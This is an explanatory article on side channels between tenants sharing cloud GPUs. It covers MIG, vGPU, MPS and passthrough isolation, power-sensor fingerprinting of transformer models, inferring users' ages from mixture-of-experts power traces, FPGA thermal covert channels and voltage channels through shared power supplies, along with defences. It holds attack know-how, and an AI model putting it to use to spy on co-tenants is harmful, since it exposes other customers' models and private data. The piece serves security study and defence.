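# GPU side channels between tenants in virtualised clouds

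## How cloud tenants share a GPU and how activity can leak

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that carries out thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but data centres now also use them for machine learning and scientific computing. They are expensive to buy and run, and one customer's work often leaves much of the chip idle, so cloud providers rent the same hardware to several customers at a time. Each customer is a tenant, and tenants on the same hardware are co-tenants. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing or power draw, from which one co-tenant might infer what another's program is doing.

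Suppose a clinic rents a slice of an H100, a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA released in 2022, and runs a language model on it. A stranger rents another slice of the same card. Gu, Levine and colleagues studied a situation like this in *Behind Bars*. The stranger has no special privileges, shares no data with the clinic and cannot read its memory. The stranger can only run programs and time them, and wants to use those timings to learn which model the clinic uses or how long its prompts and answers are, since the lengths can reveal the kind of task. Whether this works depends on which parts of the machine the two tenants share, which varies because "a slice of a GPU" can mean several different things.

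### What is inside a GPU

A GPU does its arithmetic in streaming multiprocessors (SMs), and an H100 has 132 of them. Each SM has its own small, fast level-one (L1) cache. An on-chip network called the crossbar connects the SMs to a larger level-two (L2) cache that they all share, and behind that is the GPU's own memory. The card that Gu and colleagues tested had 50 MB of L2 cache and 80 GB of memory. Reading from L1 is quick, from L2 slower, and from memory much slower. A program can therefore often tell where data was by timing its own reads, and much of the side-channel literature builds on this.

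Programs use virtual memory addresses, which the hardware translates into physical ones. Looking up a translation is slow, so the GPU keeps recent ones in a small cache called a translation lookaside buffer (TLB). *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang) describes three levels of TLB on NVIDIA GPUs, the last of which serves the whole chip. GPUs also have separate engines that copy data or encode and decode video.

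A GPU runs only what a program on the CPU sends it. The program reserves GPU memory, copies its data over the PCIe bus (the link between the CPU and its expansion cards), and launches GPU kernels. A GPU kernel is a function that runs on the GPU, such as one matrix multiplication. The driver, the vendor's software on the CPU, turns each launch into work for the GPU. Language models need many launches. Gu and colleagues counted about 19,000 in one inference pass of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small model. Some operations take longer than others, so the launches are unevenly spaced, and the spacing differs from model to model.

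### Five ways to share the hardware

The five arrangements below are ordered from least to most separation on the GPU itself. Their order by software separation is slightly different, which matters when tenants use MIG without virtual machines.

**Processes or containers under one driver.** The least isolated arrangement runs every tenant's programs under one operating system, usually in containers, which package a program with its own files but share the host's kernel. If one tenant needs a newer GPU driver, every tenant on the host gets it, as Red Hat's *Designing multitenant GPU infrastructure isolation across virtualization and Kubernetes platforms* notes. Each program has its own GPU address space, so it cannot directly read another's data. By default, the programs take turns using the whole GPU for milliseconds at a time, which is called time slicing. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim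 and colleagues measured a maximum turn of about two milliseconds on three consumer cards.

An operator can instead switch on NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), which runs several programs side by side. These programs share the caches, memory bandwidth and scheduling hardware. In its MIG user guide, NVIDIA (2025) describes MPS as a tool for cooperating processes but acknowledges that people also use it for unrelated ones.

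**Time-sliced vGPU.** A hypervisor is software that runs several virtual machines (VMs) on one server and keeps them apart. NVIDIA's vGPU technology adds a manager program to the hypervisor. The manager divides the GPU's memory into fixed portions and gives each VM what looks like its own GPU. Each VM runs its own operating system and driver, but the VMs all take turns on the same SMs. On an NVIDIA A10, Jin and colleagues measured turns of at least a millisecond, mostly around two. Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Vultr all sell VMs of this type. One of Azure's has 8 GB of GPU memory, a third of the A10's total.

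NVIDIA says time-sliced vGPU provides strong memory and fault isolation, and recommends it "when strict per-VM compute isolation is not required". Tenants should take that caveat literally, because memory isolation stops one VM from reading another's data but does not rule out inferring the other's activity from timing measurements.

**Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)** divides the hardware itself. NVIDIA introduced it in 2020 with the A100, an Ampere card, and now also offers it on the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations. An administrator can create up to seven instances (four on some models), which all run at the same time. Each has its own SMs, crossbar ports, slices of L2 cache and memory controllers. On a 40 GB A100, the smallest instance has a seventh of the SMs and an eighth of the memory. AMD's MI300X has a similar feature, which Gu and colleagues couldn't test because they lacked the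 hardware.

NVIDIA tells cloud providers that MIG "ensures one client cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients". This is mainly a promise about performance. If the promise held perfectly, it would also close every timing channel inside the GPU, because a timing channel is one tenant's effect on another's speed. But a customer who pays for steady throughput will not notice a slowdown of less than one per cent, and Gu and colleagues worked with differences of that size.

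MIG instances still share the PCIe bus and the card's power supply, and on Ampere cards they also share a TLB. MIG alone has no hypervisor, so tenants in containers also share the host's kernel and driver. In that respect, it separates tenants less than a time-sliced vGPU does. An administrator can also divide one GPU instance into several "compute instances", which have their own SMs but share the parent's memory and cache, so a tenant who has bought a "MIG slice" may want to ask which kind it is.

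**MIG-backed vGPU** combines the previous two approaches. The hypervisor assigns a MIG instance to a VM, which has its own driver and runs in parallel with VMs on other instances. On an A100 or H100, each instance holds one VM, but some newer cards allow several. According to NVIDIA's *MIG-Backed vGPU*, an RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell can have four instances with up to three VMs in each, and the VMs within an instance take turns. A tenant on such a card cannot tell from the label "MIG-backed" whether anybody else uses the same SMs and cache.

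The provider can also assign a whole physical GPU to one VM, which is called **passthrough**. A hardware unit called the IOMMU, which controls the memory that each device may reach, confines the GPU to that VM's memory. No other tenant uses the GPU's SMs, caches or TLBs, and Red Hat ranks this as the strongest arrangement. However, tenants may still share other hardware in the server. NVIDIA puts eight H100s on one board and joins them with fast links (NVLink) through four switch chips (NVSwitch), and different tenants may rent different GPUs on that board. Red Hat warns that GPUs may by default take part in one shared fabric. Administrators can divide the fabric into partitions, which control who may send data to whom. Partitioning alone does not guarantee that one tenant's traffic won't slow another's on a link or switch that both still use.

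| Arrangement | What each tenant has alone | What stays shared | Do co-tenants run at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes or containers, one driver | GPU address space | Host kernel, driver, SMs, L2 cache, TLBs, memory bandwidth, PCIe | In turn; together under MPS |
| Time-sliced vGPU | VM, driver in the VM, fixed portion of GPU memory | SMs, caches and TLBs (in turn), vGPU manager, PCIe | In turn |
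| MIG | SMs, L2 slices, memory and its controllers | PCIe, power and cooling, a TLB on Ampere; host kernel and driver if tenants use containers | Yes |
| MIG-backed vGPU | As for MIG, plus VM and driver in the VM | PCIe, power and cooling, vGPU manager; on some Blackwell cards the instance itself, in turn | Yes, except VMs within one instance |
| Passthrough | Whole GPU, VM, driver | Power and cooling of the server; possibly PCIe switches and the NVLink fabric | Yes, on separate GPUs |

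Weaker forms of isolation remain in use for financial reasons. A time-sliced scheduler can give an idle VM's share of the GPU to other VMs, whereas an unused MIG instance stays idle. NVIDIA (2020) made this point in a brief on the A100, which could be shared by ten time-sliced VMs or split into seven MIG instances.

### Three kinds of signal

The most direct signals are the GPU's own telemetry and performance counters. Telemetry covers readings such as power, temperature, clock frequency and utilisation. Performance counters are hardware registers that count events such as memory requests or traffic on a link. If a tenant can read a figure for the whole card, it includes the co-tenants' activity. Kim and colleagues point out that the standard tool nvidia-smi shows ordinary users how busy the GPU is and how many processes are active. Access to these signals depends on permissions, so the vendor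 has an obvious fix. A driver or hypervisor can block access to the figure or report only the tenant's own share.

When two programs use the same component at the same time, such as the PCIe bus, each slows the other down. Observing this contention requires no permission beyond access to a clock. An observer who keeps the component lightly busy and times every request will see the delays rise and fall with the co-tenant's work. This works only while both programs are running, because the delay disappears as soon as one stops.

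A program's activity changes the contents of caches and TLBs, and those changes can remain after it stops running. In a technique called Prime+Probe, one program fills part of a cache or TLB with its own entries, waits while a co-tenant works, and then times access to each entry. Entries that the co-tenant's work pushed out are slower to access, so the pattern of slow entries reflects what that work touched. The two programs never need to run at the same time.

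Time slicing helps with contention but does little about leftover state. While one VM has its turn, the others are not running, so they cannot measure a delay. For this reason, Jin and colleagues ruled out the on-chip network and the PCIe bus as targets on vGPUs and looked for leftover state instead. They chose TLBs over caches. In a turn of a millisecond or more, a graphics program can run through far more data than the A10's 6 MB L2 cache can hold, which erases most of the pattern. The A10's last-level TLB has 2,048 entries, and with the memory pages they used, each entry covers a megabyte, for a total of about 2 GB. The TLB is therefore much harder to fill and keeps a clearer trace of the last tenant.

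Time slicing rules out most contention, with two exceptions. First, a GPU's engines do not all follow one schedule. NVIDIA's MIG guide describes the copy and video engines as separately schedulable and able to work for different programs, so a copy for one tenant could in principle overlap with another's computation. Second, the schedule itself can leak information. A program with little to do gives up its turn early, so a waiting program can measure the gap and learn how long the other ran. Kim and colleagues built their attack on this, but between ordinary processes on consumer cards, not between virtual machines. Jin and colleagues found that from inside a VM the same kind of gap approximates the length of the other VM's turn, so the underlying timing signal exists between VMs too.

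Under MIG, by contrast, co-tenants run at the same time, so they can contend for any resource the partitioning missed. But they don't share the L2 cache, which might otherwise have held leftover state. A card that time-slices several VMs inside each MIG instance could have both weaknesses, with contention across instances and leftover state within one.

Attacks that corrupt memory, such as Rowhammer, which flips stored bits by accessing neighbouring rows over and over, are a different problem.

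### Side channels, covert channels and capacity

A covert channel uses the same kind of signal as a side channel, but two programs deliberately use it to pass data across a boundary that should keep them apart, whereas the victim of a side channel does not cooperate. The sender typically keeps a shared component busy to send a 1 and leaves it alone to send a 0, and the receiver reads the bits by timing its own accesses to that component. Covert channels are a concern when, for example, malicious code is already running in a victim's VM and cannot get data out over a monitored network.

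For a victim who runs only honest software, a covert channel is weaker evidence of danger than a side channel. The sender in a covert channel can choose whichever operation produces the strongest signal and repeat it for as long as the receiver needs. A language model performs only the operations inference requires, and these may hardly disturb the shared component. A covert channel therefore proves that a signal can cross the boundary between tenants, but not that ordinary work produces a readable one. On Ampere cards, for example, Gu and colleagues' covert channel between MIG instances worked, but their side-channel attack did not, because launching a GPU kernel on those cards does not trigger the effect the attack relies on.

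Researchers usually grade covert channels by capacity, the rate at which a channel can carry information once its errors are allowed for:

$$C = R\,(1 - H(e))$$

Here $R$ is the raw bit rate, $e$ is the fraction of bits that arrive wrong, and $H$ is the binary entropy, $H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. The entropy term measures how unsure the receiver remains about each bit. For a channel that sends 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors, $H(0.015)$ is about 0.112, so the capacity is 8,500 × 0.888, or about 7,500 bits per second. The loss is 11% rather than 1.5% because the receiver does not know which bits are wrong, so the sender has to use extra bits to help it find them. At 10% errors the same channel would carry only about 4,500 bits per second. At 50% the capacity is zero because the received bits are no better than random guesses.

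The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a 0 flips to a 1 as often as a 1 flips to a 0. It gives an upper limit that a real program with error correction won't reach, but it is good enough for judging scale. At 7,500 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key takes about a thirtieth of a second to send, and a gigabyte of model weights takes twelve days.

Side-channel experiments rarely report a bit rate. Most of them do fingerprinting, in which the attacker records signals from a known list of programs, models or websites, trains a classifier on the recordings, and then uses it to identify which item on the list produced a new recording. They usually report accuracy or the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ (how often the classifier is right when it predicts an item) and recall $R$ (how many of that item's recordings it identifies; $R$ here is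 not the bit rate). Both measures depend heavily on the list. Random guessing is right 5% of the time among 20 models and 0.5% among 200 websites, and a basic classifier will label a model from outside its list as one of those on it.

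## Power and temperature readings on a shared GPU

A stranger who wanted to fingerprint the clinic's model could start by reading the GPU's sensors. Besides utilisation, nvidia-smi shows ordinary users the card's power draw, temperature, clock frequencies and memory use. Programs can get the same figures from the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), which nvidia-smi uses. It is less clear whether a tenant in a MIG instance or a virtual machine can read them. The main study of this signal assumed that such a tenant can, but did not test it.

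### What the sensors measure

Most recent NVIDIA cards measure power with shunt resistors, which are small resistors of known value on the supply lines. The voltage across a resistor gives the current, and the current multiplied by the supply voltage gives the power. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, took several cards apart and found these resistors between the power connector and the voltage regulators, upstream of the GPU chip. A sensor in that position cannot tell which tenant's program used the current. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* accordingly describes the reading as the power of the GPU and its associated circuitry, such as memory. As a rough model,

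$$P(t) = P_{\text{idle}} + P_1(t) + P_2(t) + \dots + P_n(t)$$

where $P_i(t)$ is the extra power that tenant $i$'s work draws at time $t$. A tenant who stays idle sees everybody else's total. With one busy co-tenant, that total is the co-tenant's own trace plus a constant. The model breaks down when the card reaches its power limit, because it then slows itself down and one tenant's work affects what another's draws.

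Separating each tenant's share of a GPU's power draw is hard even for the provider, who might want to charge tenants for the energy they use. *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances* (2025) reports that the hardware has no support for splitting power between MIG instances, and that no single software model estimated the split well across different workloads. An attacker with several busy neighbours would face the same difficulty. Temperature readings also combine the activity of all tenants, and they blur changes over time because the chip and its heatsink warm and cool slowly.

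A user can query the sensor as often as they like, but the answer changes only when the card refreshes it. Yang and colleagues measured this on more than 70 GPUs by running a load that switched between high and low power at a known rate and comparing it with the reported values. Newer cards turned out to give a less detailed picture than some older ones:

| Card | New power value every | Time that each value averages over |
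|---|---|---|
| Pascal and Volta cards, such as the V100 | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| Turing cards | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| Other Ampere cards, usual setting | 100 ms | 1 second |
| H100, usual setting | 100 ms | 1 second |
| H100, "instant" setting | 100 ms | 25 ms |

An A100 measures its power only a quarter of the time. The readings also have a systematic error of about 5%, which differs from card to card but is nearly constant on any one card. An attacker can therefore compare two readings from the same GPU fairly safely. Comparing a victim's trace with a profile recorded on a different GPU of the same model is riskier, since a 5% error at 300 watts is 15 watts.

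The clock frequency reading is a momentary sample with no averaging. During one long matrix multiplication on an H100, *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) recorded clocks between about 1,201 and 1,558 MHz as the card managed its power and heat. The paper also notes that nvidia-smi's continuous monitoring mode samples at most once a second, although a program can query NVML more often.

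### Identifying models from their traces

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used these readings to identify transformers, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer is a stack of similar layers, each with several attention heads that compute in parallel how the parts of the input relate to one another. In the translation models the researchers studied, a group of layers called the encoder reads the input, and a second group, the decoder, writes the output one word at a time.

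The first test used a small, custom-built translation model with one encoder layer, one decoder layer and eight attention heads, running on a laptop GPU, the GTX 1660 Ti. Power rose to about 6 watts while the encoder ran, then climbed in steps to about 20 watts during decoding. The researchers attribute these steps to the decoder processing everything it has written so far, so that each new word takes more computation than the last. Models with more layers produced more steps and drew up to 30 watts. A convolutional network, an older type of model used here for image recognition, stayed at about 27.5 watts throughout.

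Their choice of sampling rate is hard to follow. They wanted to sample at 10 or 100 Hz, but a single inference finished too quickly to show a trend. They then tried to lengthen the trace by sampling at 1 Hz, though the lowest rate they could get was 7 Hz. Sampling more slowly gives fewer readings per inference without making the inference last longer. In later experiments they used the simpler method of repeating the inference, first 100 times in a row on the laptop card and then continuously for 120 seconds on an A40, a data-centre card.

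All the classification results come from the A40. For each model, Chaudhuri and colleagues recorded 100 traces of power and temperature, each lasting 120 seconds and sampled at 7 Hz, and let the card cool to 28 °C before each one. They trained a small convolutional network on 80% of the traces and tested it on the rest. They used nine models of their own, eight public language models and eight public vision models, with each public set drawn from four families.

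| What the classifier had to identify | Possible answers | Best accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attention heads, custom models | 4 | 100% | not given |
| Number of layers, custom models with 16 heads | 4 | 96.25% | not given |
| Family of a public language model | 4 | 95% | 89% |
| Number of heads, T5 language models | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Number of layers, Meta language models | 2 | 100% | 100% |
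| Family of a public vision model | 4 | 91.25% | 84.75% |
| Number of heads within the Google, Meta or Microsoft vision family | 2 or 3 | 100% | 100% |

The family results are well above chance, but the right baseline is higher than the 25% expected from guessing at random among four families. Four of the eight language models belong to the T5 family, so always answering "T5" would be right half the time. Always answering "Meta" would be right for 37.5% of the vision models.

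The perfect scores for heads and layers don't show that the attack can work out these numbers for an unfamiliar model. The four T5 models have 8, 12, 16 and 32 heads, but they also differ greatly in overall size. The classifier only had to tell these four known models apart, each labelled with its number of heads, and it probably relied on how much power the whole model drew. It would have given a model with 20 heads one of the same four labels. Chaudhuri and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that the most downloaded public models share a small set of architectures, so a modest list can cover many victims. That is reasonable when the victim runs a popular model unchanged, but such a list helps less against a custom model. None of the eight language models has the decoder-only design that most chatbots use.

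The test conditions also favoured the attacker. The victim's model ran without pause for two minutes from a fixed starting temperature, whereas a real service has busy and quiet periods. The paper reports no test of whether an attack trained on one A40 can identify models on another, where the 5% sensor error could matter.

Background work reduced the attack's accuracy surprisingly little. With a matrix multiplication running alongside the victim, average accuracy was 89.25% for the model family, 92% for Meta's models and 87% for T5. Three or four concurrent processes lowered it only slightly. Another comparison used a large matrix multiplication, an image classifier or a vision transformer as the background job, and the large multiplication lowered family accuracy by 4%. These jobs kept the GPU consistently busy and so added a fairly steady amount of power. Co-tenants whose jobs start and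 stop unpredictably would probably hide a victim better.

To show why an architecture is worth stealing, the researchers built substitutes for the victims' models. A substitute translation model with the right number of layers and heads produced output that scored about 93 out of 100 for similarity to the reference text. In a second test, slightly altered images that fooled the substitute vision models also fooled two Google models 83% to 99% of the time. The researchers' tables include no substitute with the wrong number of layers or heads, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the leaked details.

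### What a slow sensor can and cannot show

At 7 Hz, a 120-second trace has 840 readings, one every 143 milliseconds. If the clinic's model writes a token (a word or part of one) every 50 to 60 milliseconds, it writes between two and three tokens from one reading to the next. An observer needs more than two readings per repetition to follow a repeating pattern, which here means more than 33 to 40 readings a second, so 7 Hz is too slow to show the power used for one token.

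Sampling faster wouldn't help much on the A40. According to NVIDIA, the standard power reading on Ampere cards is an average over one second, except on cards built on the A100's chip. Each reading therefore covers about 17 to 20 tokens, and the 840 readings contain only about 120 non-overlapping averages. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) found one-second averages too coarse for measuring energy use over short stretches of token generation, and relied mainly on NVML's running total of energy consumed. An operator who hides the power reading from tenants should also hide this total, because tenants could calculate average power from its change over time.

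An A100 measures power for only 25 milliseconds in every 100. If a model produced a token steadily every 55 milliseconds, the readings would show a false ripple about half a second long, much as a film can make a spinning wheel seem to turn slowly. Yang and colleagues saw this effect with their artificial load. The ripple might hint at the model's average speed, but many different speeds produce the same ripple. Only the older Pascal and Volta cards, which update every 20 milliseconds, refresh often enough to follow individual tokens even in principle.

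Slow sensors can still reveal anything that lasts for seconds, such as whether a GPU is busy, roughly how large a model it is running, and when a job starts and stops. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) cites work by Rahman and Tajdari in which readings taken once a second reliably detected the training of language models when the operator wasn't trying to hide it. The length of an answer might leak too. An answer of 400 tokens takes 20 to 24 seconds at the speeds above, so an observer who knew the model's speed and could see the start and end to within a second could estimate the length to within a few dozen tokens. This would work best on a server that handles one request at a time, because busy servers process many requests together and the power reading would show only their combined load.

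### Which tenants can read the sensors

Chaudhuri and colleagues present their work as an attack between cloud tenants. In their threat model, the provider divides a GPU with MIG and gives each instance to a separate VM. The attacker runs nvidia-smi in one VM to watch a victim in another. They argue that this must work because the readings come straight from physical sensors and "cannot be virtualized, even with MIG".

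The paper's experiments didn't test what a tenant can see from inside a VM. It describes no trace recorded in one VM while the victim ran in another. It says the tests with background work took place in "MIG-enabled" environments, but the A40 doesn't support MIG. NVIDIA's *Supported GPUs* lists only the A100 and the A30 among Ampere cards, and the GTX 1660 Ti belongs to a generation older than MIG. On the A40, most likely several ordinary processes shared the whole card. That is a real sharing arrangement, and the results count as evidence for it.

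*Monitoring GPU Performance*, in NVIDIA's 2026 guide to its vGPU software, contradicts the claim. A VM with a vGPU can read only five metrics: compute use, memory-controller use, video encoding, video decoding and memory occupied. Power and temperature read as zero or "N/A", depending on the tool, and the VM's tools cannot monitor any other GPU in the server. The hypervisor can read the physical card's power and temperature and each vGPU's utilisation. The Energon paper reproduces nvidia-smi output from the A40 showing 42 °C and 79 watts, which also counts against the claim because a vGPU guest under the 2026 software wouldn't receive those figures.

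The claim conflates dividing a power reading among tenants with withholding it from them. The sensor cannot accurately divide a card's power use by tenant, but the hypervisor doesn't need that division if it can withhold the whole reading. NVIDIA's guide describes how the software should behave, which is weaker evidence than an independent test, and providers with older versions may expose more. Still, showing that this attack crosses a vGPU boundary would first require showing that the guest can read the sensor.

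MIG-backed vGPUs have the same restriction on power and temperature. Their users can get some extra detail about activity in their own instance, such as how busy the SMs and memory are, reported once a second. NVIDIA supports this only when one vGPU has all of the instance's memory, so VMs that take turns within an instance don't receive it.

MIG without virtual machines is more exposed. On a GPU in MIG mode, NVIDIA has already disabled the standard utilisation queries and lets only privileged users list the processes running across the whole card. The documentation entries for power, temperature and total energy list no such restrictions. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed that a program without administrator rights could read the power draw of an entire A100 from a container given only one small MIG instance.

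With passthrough, the tenant sees the full power and temperature readings of its GPU, and the hypervisor can no longer monitor the card. No co-tenant uses that GPU, so the main remaining leak might be heat from the previous customer. Chaudhuri's team had to let their cards cool between runs because of leftover heat, and a tenant who received a warm card could guess that somebody had used it recently.

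| Arrangement | Power and temperature | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Processes or containers, one driver | Whole card, all tenants | Whole card, all tenants |
| MIG without VMs | Whole card, all tenants | Standard card-wide figures unavailable |
| Time-sliced vGPU | None | Own VM only |
| MIG-backed vGPU | None | Own VM only; more detail if it has the whole instance |
| Passthrough | Own GPU only | Own GPU only |

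The table applies to NVIDIA cards. Chaudhuri and colleagues tested only NVIDIA GPUs, but they expect their method to extend to other makers' GPUs. AMD has a comparable monitoring tool, AMD SMI.

### Reading power across a MIG boundary

The container test was a small part of the study by Fu and colleagues. Their main experiment tested whether a GPU's power readings alone could reveal something about a person whose text a model had already processed. The victim's model ran in a MIG instance with three compute slices and 40 GB of memory on an A100. The observer was a program running under a different, unprivileged account on the same host. It ran no GPU work and read the whole card's power every 20 milliseconds. An A100 refreshes that value every 100 milliseconds, so about five readings in a row would have been identical.

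The attack depends on two features of the victim's model, Granite-4.0-H-Tiny. First, the model keeps part of its memory of a conversation in a fixed-size block of numbers called the recurrent state. Second, it is a mixture-of-experts model, so each of its 40 layers has many small subnetworks ("experts") and uses only six for each token. The recurrent state influences which experts the model selects, so two people's sessions can use different experts even when both receive the same new words.

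To turn this into a power signal, the researchers processed the private session together with 15 copies of one public reference conversation. The copies always picked the same experts, so over eight tokens they used 40 × 8 × 6 = 1,920 groups of expert calculations. The private session added a group whenever it picked an expert that the copies hadn't. In a check on 32 private sessions, this added between 209 and 465 groups, which increased the processing time.

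One such batch would finish far too quickly for the sensor, so the researchers repeated the calculation on about 30 copies of the saved sessions, which stretched each measurement to roughly half a minute. The private session delayed the finish by about a second on average, and the observer could see the delay because the card's power drops when the work ends. Using four different reference conversations gave four delays per person. A model trained on other people's sessions then estimated the person's age from these delays.

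The test used 60 synthetic authors from a public research dataset. The age estimates were off by 7.8 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age in the training data. Using the exact expert choices instead of power readings gave an error of 7.6 years. The power sensor therefore lost very little of the available information, and most of the remaining error arose because expert choices reveal age only weakly. Measuring each synthetic author took 320 seconds.

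Fu and colleagues got those results after removing the other MIG instance and keeping other jobs out of the victim's. In a second version they left a small neighbouring instance in place, kept the model's complete memory of each conversation, and had the observer's account send the public requests itself. The error rose to 9.6 years, which was only 1.7 years better than guessing the median, though the improvement was still statistically significant (p = 0.0245).

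An ordinary co-tenant would find even this hard to arrange. The observer had to make the victim's service continue a private session repeatedly, and could do so only because the service had given it a handle to that session. It also needed calibration measurements from the same run. The study didn't attempt the attack from inside a container. The observer that estimated ages used an account on the host, and a separate program read the card's power from inside a container. Neither part of the study involved a virtual machine.

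The simpler attack is probably the more practical worry for a tenant in a MIG container. The container test shows that the signal can reach a neighbour, and the Energon results show that such a signal can identify a known model on an undivided card. Neither study fingerprinted a model from another MIG instance, but there is no obvious reason the attack would fail on a card with one or two busy tenants.

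### Restricting access to the sensors

Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA before publication. They write that NVIDIA approved publication and offered to acknowledge them on its product security page, with a statement that telemetry should be disabled for more security-sensitive uses such as confidential computing and MIG. NVIDIA also told them it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose.

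Operators therefore have to do this themselves unless the driver disables the readings by default. The A100 in the container test ran driver version 560, from 2024, so the test does not cover newer drivers. But the NVML reference for version 580, from September 2025, still lists no MIG restriction on power readings. A tenant can check by running nvidia-smi in their own container. If it shows a power figure for the card, other tenants on the card can probably see one too.

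The researchers propose that GPU makers reserve the sensors for administrators and show other users only key figures such as utilisation and memory use. NVIDIA's vGPU software already works much like this, and Linux restricted access to processor energy meters after a similar attack. The utilisation figure would have to cover only the tenant's own work, or it would become a new side channel. The researchers also suggest that people who run models prepare several smaller variants of a model and choose among them at random, so that no single trace identifies it.

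They add that a tenant could receive a warning when power or temperature gets too high, and that the card could be throttled slightly to keep it stable. This would need some care in a shared system, because if one tenant's heavy work caused a warning or slowdown for everybody, the others would learn about it without reading a sensor.

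## Electrical and thermal signals outside the GPU's own sensors

Even if the provider hid every GPU reading, including the whole-card power that Fu and colleagues read from a container, the clinic's GPU would still draw current and give off heat. It would also still share a power supply and cooling air with other hardware. Whether a stranger could use these signals depends on what measuring tools the stranger has.

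### Heat left on an FPGA

Several cloud providers rent out field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer can rearrange. The providers normally hide the chip's built-in voltage and temperature monitors, but a tenant can build a substitute from the chip's own logic. The usual design is a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose output keeps flipping between 0 and 1. The flipping rate depends on the chip's temperature and supply voltage, so a tenant can roughly measure either one by counting the flips. Running thousands of these loops at once also heats the chip effectively.

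*Temporal Thermal Covert Channels in Cloud FPGAs* (Tian and Szefer, 2019) describes a way to pass data between successive users of the same FPGA. The sender heated the chip to send a 1, or left it cool to send a 0, and then logged out. The next user loaded a sensor onto the chip and checked whether it was still warm. Tian and Szefer ran the test remotely on Microsoft's Catapult servers at the Texas Advanced Computing Center. This is an academic facility rather than a commercial cloud, but they still had to cope with real data-centre cooling.

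The channel is very slow. The largest heater took about four minutes to bring the chip to a steady temperature. With the time needed to load both designs and read the sensor, each bit takes 278 seconds, or about 13 bits an hour, even if the receiver gets the chip immediately. Heat spreads across the chip too quickly for a single board to hold more than one bit. On eight boards, every bit arrived correctly after gaps of up to two minutes between users. Error correction could extend the gap to about 160 seconds, when the error rate was near 30%.

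The errors go mostly one way, because a warm chip cools down but a cold one doesn't warm up by itself. Tian and Szefer therefore used a different capacity formula from the symmetric one. If a fraction $e$ of the 1s fade into 0s, each board carries

$$H\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{e}{2}\right)-\tfrac{1}{2}H(e)$$

bits. At $e = 0.3$ this comes to about half a bit.

A sender can use many boards at once. Tian and Szefer estimated that leaking a 128-bit key through 128 Amazon FPGAs would take under five minutes and cost $16 at 2018 prices, though they didn't try it on Amazon. The estimate assumes that the receiver gets the same 128 boards straight after the sender and can tell them apart. *On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud* (2020) also notes the need to identify individual chips in the provider's infrastructure. A provider can stop the channel by leaving each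 board idle for about ten minutes between customers.

Reads and writes to a drive can produce the heat without a purpose-built heater. *Security Evaluation of Thermal Covert-channels on SmartSSDs* (2023) used a storage drive with an FPGA attached. One user's reads and writes warmed the drive, and another user's FPGA circuit could measure the warmth for up to a few minutes afterwards.

### A GPU's load seen through a shared power supply

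A thermal side channel works only if the two users are on the same device or very close to it. Voltage changes reach further, because when one component suddenly draws more current, the power supply's output dips slightly and everything else on that supply receives the lower voltage.

Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer (2020), in *C3APSULe*, used voltage changes in a shared power supply to send data between separate boards. They tested FPGAs, CPUs and GPUs as senders, always with an FPGA as the receiver. One FPGA board running at full load lowered a 12-volt supply by only about 18 millivolts, and the receiving board has a regulator meant to remove such changes. In one experiment, counting oscillations alone recovered 53% of the bits, little better than guessing. Accuracy rose to more than 98% when the researchers added circuits that strained the receiving board's regulator, so that it could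 no longer hold the voltage quite steady.

For the GPU tests they used two desktop computers, one with a GT 430 and the other with a GTX 750 Ti. Both are small consumer cards. A stress-test program kept the GPU fully busy to signal one state and stopped to signal the other, while four FPGA boards listened in turn:

| Receiving board | Accuracy with GT 430, 850 W supply | Accuracy with GTX 750 Ti, 1,300 W supply | Reported rate |
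|---|---|---|---|
| First Artix 7 | 76% | 97% | 2.0 bits/s |
| Second Artix 7 | 70% | 87% | 2.0 bits/s |
| First Kintex 7 | 94% | 96% | 0.03 bits/s |
| Second Kintex 7 | 89% | 100%, with 0s and 1s swapped | 0.03 bits/s |

After allowing for errors, a rate of 2.0 bits per second gives a capacity of about 1.6 bits per second at 97% accuracy and only 0.24 at 70%. Even these figures are too high, because the reported rates count only measuring time. The researchers waited three seconds after starting the GPU's load and three more after stopping it, which would add roughly six seconds to each bit.

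A GPU can send signals through a shared power supply, but the experiment provides little evidence on whether an ordinary GPU job would be detectable this way. The senders alternated between full load and idle. In the CPU tests on one of the computers, the channel needed four to seven busy threads to work, which suggests that light or irregular work would often go undetected. A modern data-centre GPU draws far more power than either of these cards and might cause larger dips, but the paper has no data on that, and a GPU server's power supplies and regulators would also be different.

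The tests ran in a laboratory, mostly with the FPGA boards side by side outside the computer case. The paper gives no distance, but the channel depends on a shared power supply, and it worked between FPGA boards even when they used different cables from that supply. A tenant repeating the GPU attack in a cloud would need an FPGA powered by the same supply as the victim's GPU. Some providers ban ordinary ring oscillators, but alternative designs that get past such bans worked in these tests. Separate power supplies would be a stronger defence, because the signal would have to pass back through the building's wiring and through two conversions from alternating to direct current.

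### Voltage and heat between customers of a data centre

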